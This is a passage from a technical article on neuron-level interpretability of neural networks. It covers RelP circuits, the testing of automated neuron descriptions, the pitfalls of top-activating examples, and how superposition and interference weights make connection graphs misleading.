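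RelP also scores each neuron's effect on the output by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output in the simplified copy. For a pair of contrasting inputs, it uses the change in activation instead. Edges can then show how much of the output passes along each connection. If a neuron has an activation of 5 and a score of 0.3, and an earlier neuron contributes 2 of the 5, then 2/5 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the output passes through the edge between them.

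### Activations or outputs?

Earlier studies had often concluded that circuits of neurons were too large to be useful. According to Arora and colleagues, one reason is that those studies treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons, instead of the neurons' activations before the layer multiplies them by its output weights. The output coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

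For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and output weights (1, −1, 1, 1). Its effect on the stream is (2, −2, 2, 2). Including this effect takes one node in a circuit made of activations, but four in a circuit made of output coordinates. In a real model, the output vector has thousands of coordinates, and most neurons write to many of them.

In experiments by Arora and colleagues, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. The scores of the activations also had more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for more of the total effect. The researchers hypothesize that the privileged basis is the reason.

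### How many neurons does subject-verb agreement need?

The main test was whether a circuit could choose the right verb form. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The sentences came in pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural. They followed four templates, with 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over a dataset. They then compared the scores of the two verb forms. Their measure of faithfulness is

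(difference with only the circuit − difference with all neurons averaged) / (difference in the full model − difference with all neurons averaged)

If the three differences are, in order, 3.3, 0.5 and 4.0, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The researchers also did the reverse, replacing the circuit's activations with averages and leaving the other neurons alone. They call the result completeness, although the ideal value is 0. This test matters because other neurons might be able to do the task without the circuit, even if the circuit is enough on its own.

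With RelP, about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Integrated Gradients, an older method that averages gradients over several steps, produced larger circuits and needed ten backward passes through the model, compared with one for RelP.

The 200 neurons account for the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, but not for everything it does with the sentence. The attention heads kept working normally, and the other neurons kept their average activations. These averages could still help the model predict a verb, since one comes next in every test sentence.

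### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders because they assume individual neurons are too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with existing sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of autoencoder features were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons with Integrated Gradients, but the gap disappeared with RelP. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons were also competitive with autoencoders of different sizes.

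Neurons also have the practical advantage of reproducing the MLP layer exactly. A sparse autoencoder leaves an error, which a circuit may have to include as an extra node that nobody can interpret. Still, these experiments compare the size of circuits that achieve a similar result, not how easy the individual nodes are to understand.

The result also doesn't hold for every kind of learned feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used RelP to build graphs of neurons and compared them with graphs of transcoder units on 30 prompts. It used a replacement score, which measures how much of the influence from input to output passes through the units in the graph instead of through errors. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than MLPs limited to a similar number of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

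### A small circuit can have many edges

Arora and colleagues tested connections separately. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which had up to 500,000 edges between them for each example, and kept only the largest edges. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of more than 80%.

The best version of the method counted direct effects and those passing through attention but ignored paths through other MLP neurons, which avoids counting an indirect path both as one edge and as part of another. Even this graph had far too many edges for a person to read. A few neurons can be enough for a task even when the connections between them are complicated.

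The researchers acknowledge that even a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They suggest grouping neurons and improving the automatic descriptions of what they do. CircuitLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, applies a related approach to transcoder units.

### From Dallas to Austin

Another experiment used questions that seem to require two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Earlier researchers had used cross-layer transcoders, whose hidden units can write to several later layers, to find features for these steps in a different model.

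For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the top five next tokens. They read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons and selected 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

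They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups, all except "state". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. This supports the idea that the model represents Texas before it arrives at Austin, and that a few neurons play a large part in doing so.

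One neuron from layer 23 was important across all 50 questions of this kind. Its description links it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation alone could make the model's top answer the state instead of the capital for most questions.

However, the six groups cover only 23 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The multiplier also varied between groups. The experiment shows that some neurons in the circuit have effects that fit their descriptions, but not that most do. Even some of the selected neurons fit their group only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un".

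The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every task and at many token positions. These neurons can have large scores. When the model inferred a user's gender in a separate experiment, one of them accounted on average for 9.7% of the output score if the answer was "non-binary" and 13.5% if it was something else. Removing such neurons makes the graph easier to read but leaves out part of what contributes to the answer.

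### Do the neurons in a small circuit have one meaning each?

A small circuit shows that a few neurons can be enough for a task, but those neurons may still be polysemantic. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural nouns and cooking. If no test sentence mentions cooking, the neuron looks like a plural detector, and the circuit works just as well as if the neuron responded only to plural nouns.

Arora and colleagues' addition experiments include a possible example. They gave the model 10,000 problems and looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the answer. One neuron in layer 21 scored higher on a problem whose answer ended in 1 than on a problem with a different last digit in 99.9% of comparisons. Yet according to its automatic description, which comes from ordinary text, this neuron responds to the word "and" before a list.

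The neuron may have two unrelated functions, or the description may be wrong. The researchers note that the descriptions usually miss the neurons' role in addition and mention something more general, such as numbers or dates. A graph built from addition problems can't show which explanation is right, because it contains no other kind of text.

Some neurons in the agreement circuits are also hard to describe with a single label. In one circuit, the highest-scoring neuron activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns, such as the word for "person". All of these words are singular, but a label such as "singular" would predict the wrong effect in one of the two languages.

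## How is an explanation of a neuron tested?

A researcher who says that a neuron detects dates could mean that the neuron fires on dates, that it fires on nothing else, or that the model uses it to handle dates. Each of these claims can be true without the others, so they need different tests.

### Predicting activations on new text

If a description is good, someone who has read nothing else should be able to predict the neuron's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this test, called simulation scoring, with the language model GPT-4:

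1. GPT-4 reads the passages that activate a neuron most, with the activation on each token, and writes a short description.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 reads only the description and some new passages, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. It reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score was 0.151.

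A low score can mean that the description is poor, that the simulator is poor, or that the neuron has no short description. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes an experiment that helps to separate these possibilities. The OpenAI researchers searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, and found directions with an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the search selected for high scores, but it shows that GPT-4 could describe and simulate some directions in that layer.

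Choi and colleagues improved the method and described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.05 each. They generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and kept the one with the highest score. Scores can differ widely between candidates. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55.

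These scores depend heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator for the task, and when they used an ordinary language model instead, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, although the automatic descriptions scored higher with both simulators.

Correlation also ignores scale. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 8, predictions of 0, 0, 1 and 2 get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues had a stricter alternative, the ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

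ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the neuron fixed at its average)

If the two changes are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is 0.6. An error that has little effect on the output lowers this score only slightly. Calculating the score takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation.

Simulation scoring also tends to give overly broad descriptions scores that are too high. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers all of these cases but also predicts many activations that don't occur. These errors may not show up in the test, because usually half or more of the test passages activate the neuron strongly.

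In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show how a test can miss a serious error in a neuron's description. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues tested each neuron's description on five of the neuron's top passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so only a random passage could expose the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of what it covers is wrong.

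### Writing inputs to fit the description

A more direct way to find such mistakes is to write sentences that contain dates and see whether the neuron fires. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. To check for the opposite error, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had the language model decide whether the description covered them.

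On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the inputs on which the neurons fired (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. So the descriptions were informative, but even some of the best were often wrong. One neuron that supposedly responded to four-digit years fired on "1959" in a sentence about Cuba but not on "2003" in another sentence. It also fired in a sentence about improving a website.

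Within this group, neurons with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). However, all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowered recall as much as a strong one. A higher threshold might have given better results. Ambiguous descriptions also caused trouble. More than 30% of those in the full dataset contain "related to", and it isn't clear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

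Some methods compare only a neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the explanation with its average on unrelated inputs. Atkinson and Feucht describe one called SASC, which divides the difference by the neuron's standard deviation. If a neuron has a standard deviation of 2 and averages 5 on sentences about dates and 1 on other text, its score is (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. But a neuron that also fires just as strongly on prices could get almost the same score, because few of the unrelated sentences would mention a price. The test would not reveal that the explanation "dates" is incomplete.

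### Changing the neuron's activation

Even a perfect prediction of when a neuron fires doesn't show what its firing does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it could help the model count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested how a neuron affects a model's output by copying the neuron's activation from one input to another. For example, a model should complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher records the neuron's activation on the first prompt and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

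The researchers ran tests of this kind on tasks that involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Since one neuron might have little effect, they changed groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept. For most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as random groups of the same size, though neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. In every task, the researchers got much larger effects when they ignored the descriptions and chose neurons that were active on the relevant words in the test sentences and inactive on the others.

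They never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Single neurons may still have a role that this test misses, because other neurons may carry the same information and because a neuron can make 2001 more likely without making it the top answer. Arora and colleagues later found one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that could switch the answer from a capital to a state.

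A positive result can also mislead. If the model gets dates wrong after a researcher removes the supposed date neuron, the removal may have damaged the model in general. To rule this out, the researcher must remove other neurons with similarly strong activations and output weights, and test the model on tasks unrelated to dates.

### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Most descriptions of a neuron start from the inputs that activate it most, and these depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, an older language model, and looked at unit 221 in the final layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the unit most were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters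 taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only the Wikipedia sentences might have called it a date neuron.

Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a unit's top-activating examples or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 units, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

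However, the annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, so the units were no easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing sentences with similar meanings close together and each dataset in its own region. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction within a region are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model.

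The units in this study are coordinates of BERT's final output vector. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, so the result for random directions may not fully apply to them. The dependence on the dataset is a problem for any neuron.

Top examples also leave out most of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on its accuracy and error for each of 50,000 images. They then calculated how much of each neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most:

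| Images with the highest activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 77% |

An image in the top 15 matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but a description based on so few images covers very little. Part of the effect on the other images may arise because the researchers removed neurons by setting their activations to zero. If a neuron usually has a small positive activation, this disturbs the network even on images where the neuron's response is nothing unusual.

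A neuron's lower activations can have a clear meaning of their own. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. The top examples alone would suggest that it detects only snow.

*Beyond Top Activations*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, applies the same lesson to human evaluation. It uses a model to choose the most informative inputs to show human raters, instead of only those with the highest activations.

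### Describing a neuron with several concepts

Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. For neuron 136, such a description might look like this, with made-up weights:

predicted activation = 3 × P(snow) + 1 × P(dog)

P(snow) is the probability that the image contains snow. The predicted activation is 3 for an image that certainly shows snow and no dog, and 1 for an image that certainly shows a dog and no snow. For the neurons in ResNet-50's last group of layers, these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The ablation scores were much lower, at 0.07 and 0.02, so even the better descriptions were poor substitutes for the neurons.

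*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write several broad descriptions of a neuron in a language model and split them into single conditions. The method groups similar conditions, takes one from each group and rewrites it up to five times to raise its simulation score. The paper analyses the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models, and reports an average of about five concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

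Rewriting raised the average scores by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. The only numerical comparison is with the same method without rewriting, so the scores don't show that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one.

The number of concepts may also exaggerate how polysemantic the neurons are. One Llama neuron got three descriptions, each of which includes the one before it: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The neuron's earlier, single description was of certain American cities, mostly in connection with a university. Testing the neuron on sentences about towns without a university would help show which description is right.

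### Additional tests for claims based on weights

All these tests also apply to a claim derived from a neuron's connections. If the graph suggests that a neuron detects dates, the neuron should fire on new sentences with dates. But a correct label doesn't prove that the connections work as described, so the connections need further tests.

A readable graph could be a coincidence. Suppose seven of a neuron's ten strongest inputs come from earlier neurons that respond to dates. If 5% of all earlier neurons respond to dates, ten chosen at random would almost never include seven that do. If 60% do, ten chosen at random would include at least seven about 38% of the time. Shuffling the weights among the earlier neurons and rebuilding the graph many times gives a similar comparison without a formula.

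In a transformer, shuffling the virtual weights can make a graph look more significant than it is. If the seven date neurons have nearly the same output vector, any input vector that points towards one also points towards the other six. A random input vector could then have a graph full of date neurons, much as random directions in BERT had top sentences with a common topic. Shuffling the weights individually breaks up this group, so the shuffled graphs will rarely look as coherent as the real one. A fairer control is to draw random input vectors of the same length, compute their virtual weights to the same earlier neurons, and see how often people who don't know which graphs are real find a theme in them. Geva and colleagues used random vectors as a similar control for lists of tokens, and some of the lists from random vectors also had patterns.

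The strong edges also have to affect the neuron on real inputs. A large edge contributes nothing on dates if its source never fires on them. If the source has the same activation on all text, the edge acts like part of the bias and doesn't explain why the later neuron responds more to dates. We can measure how much an edge explains by subtracting its average contribution on other text from its average contribution on dates. If the neuron's pre-activation is 10 higher on dates and the ten edges in the graph account for only 4 of this, the graph is missing most of the explanation.

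Researchers can then replace the contributions of the graph's edges with averages and check whether the neuron still fires on dates. They can also run the opposite test, keeping these contributions and averaging the rest. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits in both ways.

Finally, a graph's reliability depends on the labels of the neighbouring neurons. If a neuron has five important neighbours and each label has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because the same language model often writes all the labels. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to write and test descriptions, since two copies of one model can make the same mistake and still produce a high score.

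A neighbour's label may also be right about its strongest activations but wrong about the ones that matter for a particular connection. Suppose a later neuron detects dogs and has a large positive weight from neuron 136. If neuron 136 is labelled "snow", the connection looks like a mistake, or like evidence that the later neuron detects sled dogs. The connection makes sense once the label includes neuron 136's weaker response to dogs. Some neighbours also need a separate tested label for each sign of their activation. For example, Choi and colleagues found a gated neuron in Llama whose activation is positive in passages that mention the east, such as the East Coast, and negative in passages about the Pacific Northwest. A positive connection from this neuron means that the first kind of passage raises the later neuron's pre-activation and the second kind lowers it.

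## Why do the connections mislead when a neuron responds to unrelated features?

The edges between polysemantic neurons can mislead even if every neuron in a graph has a correct and complete label, because all the features a neuron responds to share one set of output weights.

### One edge for many pairings

Suppose a transformer neuron A responds to cats and cars, and a later neuron B responds to pets and vehicles. We can think of A's output weights as the sum of a part that serves cats and a part that serves cars. B's input weights are the sum of a part for pets and a part for vehicles. The edge from A to B is the dot product of the two sums, so it adds up every pairing of their parts:

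(cat + car) · (pet + vehicle) = cat · pet + cat · vehicle + car · pet + car · vehicle

Here is an example with made-up parts in a stream of two dimensions:

| | Pet part (1, 0) | Vehicle part (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat part (2, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Car part (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |

The edge is the sum of the four products, which is 4. A researcher sees only A's output weights (1, 2), B's input weights (0, 2) and the edge, and can't recover the four products from these. If A's parts were instead (1, 0) for cats and (0, 2) for cars, the weights and the edge would be the same. But the pairing of cars with vehicles would account for the whole edge, because its product would be 4 and the other three would sum to 0.

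Olah and colleagues point out in their 2020 essay that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that one connection is effectively 25 connections, which can't be considered individually.

The model doesn't keep the pairings apart either. When a cat activates A, A adds its whole output vector to the stream, including the part related to cars. At an activation of 1, A raises B's pre-activation by 4 whether a cat or a car activated it. If B responds differently to cats and cars, the difference must come from other neurons. That is why PURE and DUNE, two methods for splitting a polysemantic neuron, look at the earlier units that drive it.

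Some weights can't be divided into a part for each feature. In their 2025 note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues describe a network that has to double two features but has only one dimension to store them in. If the features don't occur together, the network can store one as a positive number and the other as a negative number, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. If that weight were the sum of two separate weights of 2, one for each feature, it would be 4, and the network would quadruple both features.

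### The other inputs and the bias

Suppose neurons A and A′ have activations of 0 or 1. A fires if feature P or feature Q is present, and A′ fires only if P is present. A third neuron, B, has a weight of 1 from each of them and a bias of −1.5.

| Features present | A | A′ | B's pre-activation | Does B fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Q | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| P and Q | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
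| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | No |

B responds to P but not to Q, because only P activates enough of B's inputs to overcome the bias. The edge from A is positive and as large as any other edge into B, and A responds to Q, so someone who reads this edge on its own would expect B to respond to Q as well. If the bias were −0.5, B would respond to Q too, but a graph that shows only the edges would look the same.

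Deleting the edge from A wouldn't make the graph more accurate, because P would then give B a pre-activation of −0.5 and B would never fire. Finding the right explanation in the weights requires adding up the edges. P reaches B through two neurons with a total weight of 2, which is more than the 1.5 B must exceed to fire, while Q reaches it through one neuron with a weight of 1.

B could detect P even if all its inputs were polysemantic. Suppose A′ fires for P or for a third feature, R. P still activates both inputs, while Q or R alone activates only one. B can then respond to P but not to Q or R alone, although no neuron before it responds only to P. Q and R together also make B fire, but if each is present on 1% of the network's inputs, independently of the other, this happens on only 0.01% of them.

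### Superposition in a toy model

The best-known small example of such interference comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and others. Its network receives a list of feature values x, squeezes them into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and tries to recover them using the same matrix:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions, so its entries are the virtual weights from each input feature to each output feature.

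Suppose the network stores three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the outputs before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the network recovers the features perfectly. If the first two features are both present with a value of 1, the outputs before the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of them comes out at half its true value.

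The task is to copy each feature to its own output, so no feature needs to affect another's output. The weights of −0.5 are all side effects of the lack of space. A researcher who didn't know the task might conclude from these weights that the network treats the three features as alternatives.

With five features in two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Each feature therefore has a weight of about 0.31 to each neighbour, and ReLU doesn't remove the resulting interference because it is positive. A bias of −0.31 removes it but also lowers the feature's own output from 1 to 0.69, so the network needs larger weights to compensate. Olah and colleagues found this five-pointed arrangement in toy networks trained on features that were each present about a quarter of the time.

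In trained toy networks, the most common and important features get their own dimensions, while rarer or less important ones overlap more, according to the summary in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). If large networks do the same, the connections of rare features will be the hardest to interpret.

### Cars among the dog neurons

In InceptionV1, the layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars. The next layer could have had one too, but Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem to respond mainly to other things, particularly dogs.

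According to Olah and colleagues, the network is only using the dog neurons to store the car feature, and a later layer can recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. In a connection graph, however, this looks like a car detector that excites dog detectors, so someone might reasonably conclude that the network treats cars as evidence for dogs, or that the car neuron has the wrong label.

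A network may use one neuron for several unrelated features because this leaves more neurons for more important tasks. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

The case is good evidence that training can mix features the network had already separated. If cars and dogs had been mixed from the start, the neurons might have been polysemantic only because the network couldn't tell the two apart. The explanation that features get mixed because it saves neurons is more speculative, since researchers have since found polysemantic neurons in networks with more neurons than they need.

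Neurons that respond to both cats and cars, such as 4e:55, cause a similar problem on the input side, since it makes sense for parts of either to excite them. Olah and colleagues say that researchers can still describe each case in which such a neuron fires and reason about its connections "to some extent".

### "Social security" in three neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from the activations of only a few neurons. They trained one set of probes to detect 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meanings differ from those of the separate words.

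For each compound, many single neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", among many other things. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

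In each of three neurons from the same layer, some other phrases produced higher activations than "social security", so no single neuron could reliably identify it. But those other phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so when Gurnee and colleagues added the three activations, the sum almost perfectly separated "social security" from every other word combination they observed. A later neuron with positive weights from all three and a suitable negative bias could make the same separation, like B in the example above. A graph would show this later neuron with three inputs, each labelled with a long list of unrelated phrases.

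Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase, such as "social security" or "prime factors", can end at a given token. The model therefore rarely has to represent two of these features at once.

The researchers also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Their reasoning predicts large input weights and strongly negative biases, and an idealised example shows why. Suppose n features lie evenly around a circle in two dimensions, and only one is present at a time. A neuron that detects one of them needs a bias low enough to block the features on either side. To have an activation of 1 for its own feature, it needs input weights of length 1 / (1 − cos(360°/n)):

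| Features on the circle | Length of input weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 20 | −19 |
| 100 | 507 | −506 |

For every neuron in the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of the input weights by the bias. The early layers had clearly different values from the others, and the researchers concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers probably use substantially more superposition than the rest.

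But the measure can't show whether an individual neuron is polysemantic. The universal neurons in GPT-2 have the same pattern, and many of them respond to a single word. Any neuron that must stay inactive on almost all inputs may need this pattern. The weights are better evidence about the early layers as a group, where they agree with what the researchers saw in the activations.

A feature can also involve several neurons without superposition. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a model could detect a living female soccer player by combining a neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A later neuron that needs all three might have the same weights and bias as a neuron that detects "social security" from three polysemantic neurons. The connections alone don't distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to know what else activates each input neuron.

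### Separating interference from real connections

If researchers could identify the edges that exist only because of interference, they could remove them. In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between the virtual weights and the ideal weights the network would have if it had enough room for all its features. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the network's error.

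The first test of these ideas used a network that had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. When the network was trained twice from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing training runs could therefore help identify interference, although it requires finding the same features in both networks, and training a large model twice is expensive.

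Copying is an unusually easy case because the real weights are much larger than most of the others. The researchers then trained a network to approximate a more complicated set of connections among 128 features, using only 16 dimensions. In that network, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers saw a similar overlap in the output weights of a feature from a one-layer language model. However, they had to search for toy settings that would reproduce this overlap, and they describe all their results as preliminary.

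Another toy network had two sets of 100 features. On each input, two features from one set were present and none from the other. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. Presumably this happens because interference between features that never occur together doesn't increase the error, so training doesn't reduce it. Some of the strongest edges in a graph may therefore connect features that are never present on the same input.

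Measuring the effect of every weight on the error takes too much computation in a large model. The researchers tried substitutes that need less, including the size of the weight, its average contribution, how often it has an effect, and a target-weighted attribution, which favours large effects on strongly active targets. The results were more promising when they measured how much the selected weights help the network than when they counted how many of the real weights each method found.

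*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how several misleading connections can combine to give the right answer. The model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its prediction is the sum of contributions from the current token, attention and the MLP layer. The current token contributes most to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP layer to "ATION". All three also score "E" fairly high, so it gets the highest total. A list of each component's strongest connections would leave out the token that the model predicts.

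Interference seems to hurt the interpretability of these weights much more than it hurts the model's performance. Researchers removed a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, one at a time, and measured the average change in the error. The total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. The ratio may differ for connections between ordinary neurons.

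### How common are polysemantic neurons?

Researchers don't agree on what share of neurons are polysemantic, and the answer depends heavily on how they measure it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for cats and 3 for cars. It is polysemantic if any activation above zero counts, but it responds to cats alone if only activations above half its maximum count. Its 20 strongest examples will probably all be cats too. If changing the neuron affects only how the model handles cats, it also doesn't meet the definition of polysemantic by Barez and colleagues.

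Researchers also have to decide what counts as one concept. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers of the Pythia models that seem to respond to a single broad context, such as French text. Fixing one such neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the error by 8% on French text and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%. The French neuron also fires on French names in texts in other languages, which could count as part of the same concept or as a second one. The researchers call these neurons apparently monosemantic, meaning they respond to one feature, but say this is extremely difficult to prove because a neuron may also respond to something very rare.

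Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to score how strongly each neuron shows signs of responding to unrelated features. They took the 50 image patches that most strongly activate a neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50, turned each patch into a vector with CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and divided the vectors into two to five clusters. The score is the product of three numbers: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the image classes, and how clearly each cluster matches one text label rather than another.

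Each number is first compared with a random baseline and converted to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The three values are then multiplied to give the score. A neuron at chance on all three would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and one with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would score 0.36.

Neurons in ResNet-50's last group of layers scored higher than those in the group before it, and most high-scoring neurons had two or three clusters. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemantic neurons become more common with depth. This seems to contradict the results from the Pythia models, where the early layers showed the most superposition, but the studies used different kinds of networks and measures. Two of the three numbers are also higher for clusters that match image classes or common words. Later layers tend to respond to whole objects, so their clusters are easier to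 match than a mixture of two textures.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the score. The ranking of neurons depends on the settings. Rankings based on 40 and 50 patches had a correlation of only 0.42, and when the text part of CLIP was replaced, the new label scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the originals. The baseline for cluster separation also has a flaw. Gupta and Kumar describe rotating all the vectors together to destroy any clusters, but a rotation doesn't change the distances between vectors, so the clusters should survive. This makes it hard to explain how cluster separation distinguished real neurons from the baseline perfectly in the last group of layers.

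The researchers also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the image patch that activated each neuron most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, but a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it significantly. This drop is surprising if the neuron responds strongly to both clusters, although a patch may also activate a neuron less against an unfamiliar background.

### Reading overlapping codes from the weights

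In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) show that polysemantic neurons don't always make the weights unreadable. They trained small networks on logical formulas with true-or-false inputs. One network had 16 inputs, a single hidden layer of 16 neurons and one output. Its formula divided the inputs into eight pairs and was true if both inputs in at least one pair were true.

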